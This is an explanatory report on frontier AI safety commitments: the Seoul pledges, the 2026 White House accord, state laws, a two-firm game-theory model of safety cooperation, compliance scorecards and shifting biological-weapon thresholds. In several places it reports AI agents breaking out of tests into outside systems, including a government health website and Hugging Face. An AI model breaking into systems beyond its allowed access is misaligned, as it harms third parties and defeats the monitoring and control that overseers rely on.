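# How companies can respond together to frontier AI safety commitments: partnerships, shared knowledge and joint safeguards

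## What companies have promised, and which promises need other companies

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises that companies make to governments about the most serious dangers of their most capable models. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to measure severe risks, set limits in advance on how much risk is acceptable, hold back any model they could not bring within those limits, and publish their plans for doing so. These promises were not legally binding. Governments have since obtained further promises from many of the same companies, and some legislatures have made parts of them law.

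A company can keep most of these promises on its own. It will keep some better with help, and a couple require another party to take part. How much a promise depends on others has a good deal to do with its wording, which is looser in places than it appeared from the announcements.

### The Seoul text

AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories. Nine are American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and seven are organisations from elsewhere: Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government added more names on 7 February 2025, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit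 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

The promises cover only "frontier AI", which the Seoul definition limits to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, describes the current generation as models that reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own. Because the definition is relative, a model that qualified in May 2024 can drop out of scope as newer models surpass it.

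Eight numbered paragraphs follow, under three "outcomes". The first outcome is about managing risk, and it takes up five of the eight.

Under paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the protections work and, again as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a company must either strengthen its protections or stop. They also promise to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, explain how they set the thresholds, and seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments. Paragraph III covers safeguards, which the text calls mitigations and which include any technical or organisational measure that lowers a model's risk. Under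 paragraph IV, companies set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy it at all. Under paragraph V, they promise to keep improving how they carry out the first four commitments.

All this goes into a safety framework, a document explaining how a company measures severe risks and what it will do when they rise. The signatories promised to publish theirs before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

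Governments at the Seoul summit named help with chemical or biological weapons as one possible severe risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Suppose a company sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model could give a person with an ordinary science degree real help in making a biological weapon. It tests each new model against that threshold, perhaps by asking it dangerous questions and having specialists mark the answers. If a model reaches the threshold, the company builds a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The company then tests the filter. If skilled testers keep getting past it, so that the risk stays above the threshold, the company has promised under paragraph IV not to release the model.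 A company that publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has a harder problem, because users may switch the filter off.

The second outcome, accountability, has a single paragraph (VI): companies assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five.

The third is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies commit to publish how they are implementing the other commitments, except where doing so would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, at least initially. It should still share what it withholds from the public with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, companies commit to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks,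 so a company that involves no outsiders could meet the literal wording by saying so.

Before the numbered paragraphs the companies also affirm eight current best practices:

- internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what it can be made to do;
- "to work toward information sharing";
- cybersecurity and insider-threat protection for unreleased weights;
- incentives for third parties to find and report flaws;
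- ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from an AI;
- public reports on what models can and cannot do;
- research on societal risks;
- work on the world's greatest challenges.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international report on the state of AI safety science, welcomed the text but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

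### Sorting the promises

A company can keep some promises without help from other companies. Publishing a framework is the clearest example, and others include securing model weights, staffing a safety team and reporting on a model's limits. Keeping these promises may still not make the world safer. If one company keeps its promise to secure its weights but thieves steal an equally capable model from a competitor, they still have what they wanted.

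A company can run its own evaluations and set its own thresholds, and most of paragraphs I and II requires no more than that. But it will do both better by working with other companies. One reason is that testing models for dangerous abilities is still new and each developer sees only its own failures, so one may rely on a test that another has already found misleading.

The second reason is comparability. The signatories may base a threshold on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of deployment or anything else relevant, as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. This could result in twenty frameworks whose thresholds no outsider could compare. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that nobody had agreed on a common, precise definition. Governments saw the gap too, and at Seoul 27 nations and the European Union, though not China, set a goal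 of developing shared risk thresholds. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation non-profit METR, told Computer Weekly that international agreement on the "red lines" was vital. In paragraph V, the companies promise to "contribute to" emerging best practice and international standards, which amounts to a weak promise to cooperate on methods, since contributing is hard to do in private.

The remaining promises need another party by definition. A company that offers rewards for finding flaws needs outsiders to find them, and those outsiders could be academics, customers or hobbyists as easily as competitors.

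Of all the commitments in the document, information sharing most naturally involves other AI companies, because they face the same attackers and the same misbehaving models. It is also among the vaguest, since the signatories promised only to "work toward" it and did not say what they would share, with whom or by when. A company that occasionally briefed its home government in confidence could plausibly claim to have complied.

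The Seoul signatories made a weak promise to share information, but they did not promise to report incidents. People often confuse the two. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among companies and others, aimed at prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority that a particular kind of safety event has happened.

Paragraph IV is hard to classify as either a promise a company can keep alone or one that needs other companies. A company can decide by itself to hold back a dangerous model, but it may not want to do so alone, because customers can move to a rival that released a similar model the same week.

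### Promises before and after Seoul

The Seoul best-practice list covers the same eight subjects as the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, from red-teaming to society's greatest challenges. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The July 2023 list was firmer in one respect, because the companies also agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards and good practice, a commitment the Seoul signatories did not repeat. Seoul added frameworks and thresholds, along with signatories from outside North America.

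Fortune (2026) reported that leading frontier companies and Indian developers endorsed the next set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. These voluntary commitments contain two core pledges. One concerns data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and the other concerns evaluations that work across languages and local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Both would benefit from companies working together. Neither addresses severe risk, which is consistent with Brookings' (2026) view that the summit marked a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development.

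Severe risk came back in September 2026, after a run of incidents in which models under test had broken into outside systems. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quoted at length. Each company will:

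1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that those controls work;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and receiving the reports.

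The accord is stronger than the Seoul text on checking, because each company promises an auditor. At Seoul, companies could leave outsiders out of the assessment as long as they said so. But the accord is weaker on consequences, since nothing in its four layers commits a company to set a threshold, publish a framework or hold back a model.

The signatories also agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who each check different things. Only the joint work on standards would make one company's clean audit comparable with another's.

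Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and then told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* pointed out that the companies already took some of the measures in some form or had already promised them. This overlap makes the accord less newsworthy, but it matters less to the accord's usefulness, because repeating an old promise with a date attached makes it worth more.

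The dates came on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. CNA carried the White House's account:

| By | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor the alignment of models, including whether they access systems in unexpected ways |
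| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Semafor wrote that the meeting added "heft" to an agreement it still called nonbinding, in a report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines make failure visible, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But they apply to each company separately, and the White House's list has no date for the joint standards.

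### Where promises have become duties

Several legislatures have made some of these commitments mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Illinois has also legislated. The US federal government still relies on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, PPC Land reported.

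Australia, the latest to announce a law, said on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six planned duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond as standards change. The Seoul text contains similar commitments for five of the six, although independent evaluation was optional there. The exception is incident notification, which owes more to recent events. On the day of the announcement, the government also released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated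 an Australian government health website, and it described the company's disclosure as inadequate. There is not yet a draft bill, a starting date or a definition of a frontier AI company.

Under the European and Californian laws, as under the Australian plans, each developer has duties to the state or the public. These measures turn promises that a company could have kept alone into law, and they add incident reporting. None of them requires a developer to warn a competitor about a new kind of attack, or to agree with competitors on how to test for a dangerous ability. The promises that need other companies are still mostly voluntary.

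### Who companies can work with

The companies meet mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, the same month as the first White House promises. Amazon and Meta joined later, bringing the membership to six. The Forum's three mandates are to develop good practice, support safety science and share information. As part of the third, members now exchange information about threats and flaws.

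METR is an independent American non-profit that studies companies' safety frameworks and measures what frontier models can do, in particular how long a task they can complete without human help.

The British and American governments each run a body that tests AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, several developers agreed to let it test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that three of the four major developers had not yet done so. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

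The Forum's membership only partly overlaps with the signatories of the Seoul commitments and the White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum and signed both. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but do not belong to the Forum. Fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese companies, are outside the Forum.

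## Why a company would cooperate with its rivals on safety

Companies that compete for the same customers and engineers do not usually help one another, so they need a reason to cooperate on safety. The usual reason comes from an argument about who pays for a safeguard and who benefits from it:

1. A safeguard costs the company that adopts it.
2. Part of the benefit goes to others, including the company's rivals.
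3. One company's accident harms all of them, through regulation, lawsuits and lost public trust.
4. Companies that act alone therefore spend too little on safety, and all of them could do better by agreeing to spend more.

The problem is free-riding, which means benefiting from other companies' safety spending without contributing to it. Even two sensible companies can end up doing this, as an example with invented numbers shows.

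### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two AI firms each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. An accident at either firm costs each firm 100, and a second accident adds no further damage. A safeguard costs a firm 8 and halves its own chance of causing an accident, to 5%.

If neither firm adopts the safeguard, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, so each firm expects to lose 19. If both adopt it, the chance falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%, so each firm expects to lose 9.75 and pays 8 for the safeguard. If only one adopts it, the chance is 14.5%, so each firm expects to lose 14.5 and the adopter also pays 8.

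| Expected cost to a firm | Its rival does not adopt | Its rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm does not adopt | 19 | 14.5 |
| The firm adopts | 22.5 | 17.75 |

Each firm would bear a cost of 17.75 if both adopted the safeguard and 19 if neither did, so both would prefer that both adopt it. But adopting it raises a firm's own cost from 19 to 22.5 if the rival does not adopt it, and from 14.5 to 17.75 if the rival does. Each firm is better off without the safeguard whatever the other does, so neither adopts it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

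A firm that adopts a safeguard alone reduces its own expected damage by only about 4.5, and its rival gets the same reduction at no cost. It will therefore pay for the safeguard only if it costs less than 4.5. If both firms adopt, each firm's expected damage falls by 9.25, so firms acting together would be willing to pay up to that much each. The case for cooperation therefore rests on safeguards that cost each firm between 4.5 and 9.25, which the two would adopt together but neither would adopt alone.

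Cooperation can close this gap in two ways. The firms can agree that both will adopt the safeguard at a cost of 8, but then each is tempted to cheat. Or they can develop the safeguard jointly to make it cheaper. If this cuts the cost to 4, each firm is better off adopting it whatever the other does, and the total cost per firm falls to 13.75. Nobody has to enforce this arrangement once the safeguard exists, although a firm might still try to let its rival pay for the development.

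### Testing the premises

Real safeguards vary a lot in cost. Some safety work pays for itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that all sixteen companies it examined had reported what their models can do, which is also good marketing. Other safeguards are expensive but affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for model weights. Anthropic (2026) said it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs". But it thought some of the protections that more capable models will need could prove impossible without collective action, such as security against the most capable state hackers, a standard that the research institute RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic was explaining why it had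 loosened its own policy, so it had an interest in stressing the difficulty. Even so, the premise about cost seems weak for many of today's safeguards and much stronger for future ones.

A company's safety work benefits its rivals because they can copy it, and because it leads to fewer accidents. Anthropic reports that after it built filters to guard against biological weapons, some other companies built similar ones. This is good for everyone, but the first company pays for the failed attempts.

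The premise about shared harm is strongest for regulation. Australia announced its plan to impose duties on every frontier AI company on the same day it published a review of an intrusion by one OpenAI agent. Restrictions can also spread without an accident. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend its newly released Fable 5 model, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

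Lawsuits fit the premise less well, because a lawsuit names a particular defendant. The same index describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims over chatbots, against companies including OpenAI and Google. A rival may suffer from the precedent, or it may gain the defendant's customers. Lost trust could also either hurt rivals or help them. The argument therefore works best for accidents serious enough that governments respond by restricting the whole industry, and rather poorly for everyday product failures.

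Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected this conclusion in September 2026, replying to calls for an industry-wide slowdown that companies already have strong reasons to move safely. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He is right that the incentive exists. In the example, each firm would adopt any safeguard costing less than 4.5 without an agreement, and Meta's delay may well have been worth it to Meta alone. But the argument for cooperation is about safeguards that cost more than that and would still be worth adopting together, and one company's delay is little evidence of how many of those exist.

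Cooperation is also limited because firms making an agreement consider only the harm to themselves, a point advocates of industry cooperation mention less often. Suppose the safeguard cost each firm 12. The two firms would refuse it even if they acted together, since it would save each only 9.25. Now suppose an accident also costs the public 300. If both firms adopted the safeguard, the public's expected loss would fall by 27.75, more than the 24 the firms would spend. Cooperation would still not get the safeguard built, but a law might, or a liability rule that made the firms pay for the public's losses.

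### What the example leaves out

Real companies differ in how much they would lose from an accident. If one firm would lose 200 instead of 100 because it has more customers, the safeguard saves it 9, so it will pay the 8 by itself. Its smaller rival then benefits without paying. An industry with one or two very large companies may therefore do better without an agreement than the example suggests.

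There are also more than two companies. If a third firm has the same 10% chance of an accident and refuses every safeguard, the original two each face an expected cost of 27.1 when neither adopts the safeguard and about 26.8 when both do. Cooperation then gains each of them about 0.3, compared with 1.25 without the third firm. With two such outsiders, cooperation loses them money. This result depends on a second accident adding no damage. If damage adds up, preventing an accident is worth the same however many outsiders there are. But the assumption is close to right for an accident that would bring severe restrictions on everybody, so the fourteen Seoul signatories outside the Frontier Model Forum affect whether its members gain from cooperating.

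Repeated play makes cooperation easier. Companies release new models several times a year, so a firm can adopt the safeguard and drop it if its rival does. A firm that cheats saves 3.25 in the first round (14.5 against 17.75) but loses 1.25 in every later round (19 against 17.75), so three rounds later it is worse off than if it had cooperated. The two firms could keep cooperating without a contract, provided that each can see whether the other has adopted the safeguard and both expect the game to continue. Neither condition can be relied on in AI, because much of a company's safety work is invisible from outside, and a company that thinks the next model will decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

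First-mover gains make cooperation harder. Delay is often the most expensive safeguard, and its cost depends on what the rival does. If both firms wait three months, neither loses customers to the other. If one waits alone and customers worth 5 move to its rival, the lone adopter bears costs of 27.5 and the rival only 9.5, and the gain from cheating rises from 3.25 to 8.25. But a company known for safety may also win cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, and some safeguards would then pay for themselves. Nobody has good figures for either effect, and their sizes probably vary by safeguard.

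### Have companies kept their promises?

If the argument is right, companies are more likely to keep undemanding promises than demanding ones. Three scorecards give some idea of whether this is true, though none measures how demanding each promise was.

Publishing a safety framework is about the easiest of these promises to keep. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline that the Seoul signatories had set themselves, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker of published frameworks, listed eleven companies that had one. Seven signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul itself, ten had published a framework. METR does not vouch for the contents of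 the frameworks it lists.

Wang and colleagues studied the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024, and two of them scored every indicator independently. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the scores at first and settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%.

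Securing model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it. This only loosely fits the prediction about expensive promises, because a company scored zero if it had published no evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some also make few models of their own, so they have little to secure.

The scores for information sharing are more relevant to cooperation. Every company had joined an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government. The researchers could find only seven that belonged to a forum that actually shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

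The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The study cannot show that membership explains the difference. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, they include some of the richest companies in the world, and one of the indicators gave credit largely for belonging to the Forum. Companies that already took safety seriously may also have been more likely to join.

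The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades are expert opinion, and the reviewers each chose their own weightings.

| Company | Score on White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework published, November 2025 (METR) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
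|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored | Yes | F |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not scored | No | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | No | F |

The index's grades matter less here than its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Pausing alone would hurt a company more than keeping any other promise these companies made, and from the two-firm example we would expect them to abandon that pledge first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.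 But the same companies published longer and more detailed frameworks over this period, so they did not retreat on everything.

### "We will if they will"

Anthropic gave the fullest public explanation for such a retreat. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, was the first safety framework from any AI company. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would have stricter safeguards in place or would pause.

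That promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote. The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened the exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Most readers seem to have missed this and taken the pledge as binding.

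On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive put it more bluntly, in a remark to TIME that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a promise it would honour regardless of its rivals. It moved more demanding measures, including security against theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. And it added three promises that depend on competitors:

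- If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

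"Highly capable" describes a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy issued by the end of May 2026.

In the two-firm example, the old promise amounted to adopting the safeguard even if that meant bearing 22.5, while the promise to match competitors amounts to adopting it if the rival does. If both firms made the matching promise and could check on each other, neither could end up as the lone adopter. The remaining outcomes would be 19 if neither adopted and 17.75 if both did, so both firms would choose to adopt. This advantage of conditional promises is the best defence of what Anthropic did.

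The promise is weak because its condition requires strong evidence about all of Anthropic's competitors, so a single secretive one is enough to release the company. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. Williams and Freund note that the company used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If every company makes the newer kind of promise, they can all keep it and remain at 19.

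Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came round to it partly because the new policy commits Anthropic to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals, and partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. However, they worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's finding four months later is consistent with that worry, though the index does not establish who was following whom. Copying can also improve safety, as when OpenAI and Google DeepMind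 adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the first one. This does not fit the simple model well, because in that model a lone adopter has no effect on what its rival does.

In the summer of 2026, the reasoning already found in company policies also appeared in public appeals. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than a slowdown itself.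 By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

The employees who signed the open letter wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and the company publicly endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This makes it harder to treat the letter as testimony from insiders against their employers. A company can benefit from claiming that it cannot act alone, though the claim may still be true.

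The chief executives followed in September. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should slow the improvement of their models when safeguards cannot keep up. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thought an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if companies spent the time on safety. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone effectively. His plan included outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. He also asked for waivers from competition law so that companies could coordinate.

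His rivals answered quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all endorse the same thing:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators on the same terms. The next day he added that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported.
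- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal from July, for an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.
- Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release.

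Of these, only Altman's promise about evaluators committed a company to do anything specific, and a company can keep that promise without slowing down. The Future of Life Institute had complained in July that earlier calls for a pause all depended on companies in several countries stopping together, that no company had offered to go first, and that nobody had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The September replies, at least as the press reported them, did not fill those gaps.

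The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's reasons for proposing a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but insisted that a handful of companies must not end up controlling frontier AI. Their suspicion has some basis, because in the two-firm example each leading firm loses less from a joint delay than from delaying alone. If the leading firms could also make newcomers wait, they would gain from the agreement even if it prevented no accidents.

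OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, without waiting for its rivals to do the same, after its agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The pause is evidence that a company can stop alone despite competition. But OpenAI had just had an accident of its own, and two weeks is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants.

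## Sharing good practice and turning it into common standards

The easiest way for AI companies to cooperate on safety is to share their methods. Sharing doesn't require any company to slow down, and it makes safeguards cheaper. In the two-firm example, the lower cost was enough for each firm to adopt a safeguard regardless of what its rival did. But publishing a method doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and a company can claim to follow "best practice" when there is no agreed definition of the term.

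People use several words for shared practice as if they meant the same thing. The differences matter here:

- A practice is what one company does.
- A guideline is what several companies, or an expert body, recommend.
- A standard is a rule precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company has followed it.
- A requirement is a rule that somebody enforces.

A legislature can require something before anyone has worked out how to check it. This has more or less happened with the threshold for help with biological weapons, one of the most widely shared items in the companies' safety frameworks.

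### One threshold, several wordings

By May 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had set a threshold for roughly the same biological danger. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the threshold as the point where a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift", where uplift means the ability a model gives someone beyond what they would have without it.

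The companies have mostly converged on capability as the basis for their thresholds, as a compromise between two alternatives. They could have used the computing power that went into a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or the estimated probability of an attack, which is more directly related to danger but very hard to estimate.

A comparison of four frameworks shows that the details differ. The wording comes from the Forum's brief, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

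| Framework | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
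| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon, as of May 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |

Two companies could run the same test, get the same result and honestly reach opposite conclusions if they use different baselines, shown in the third column. Suppose a free open-weight model already gives a novice substantial help with a weapon, and a company's new model gives the same help. The new model provides a lot of uplift compared with the tools of 2021, but none compared with what anyone can download today. The Frontier Model Forum recognised this problem but left open which kind of baseline to use. A moving baseline can hide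 a dangerous rise in what models can do, while a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes.

It also left open how much help counts as "significant" (Anthropic's word), "meaningful" (OpenAI's) or "material" (Amazon's). The Forum suggested that companies might find it useful to agree on this, because for now each developer has to use its own judgment.

Since then companies have changed their wording, but not towards a common text. The Anthropic threshold that the Forum quoted in 2025 used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year to work. Anthropic has since dropped these conditions. Google used to ask whether a model could significantly assist a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols. In its September 2025 version, it asks about expected harm, which is a better question but harder to test. OpenAI began rewriting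 its framework in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Companies agree less on thresholds for helping experts. OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, for a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model could plausibly reach either company's threshold first.

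### From words to numbers

A company still has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, usually by testing it. OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, on 30 October 2026 shows unusually clearly how much that decision depends on the testing method. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

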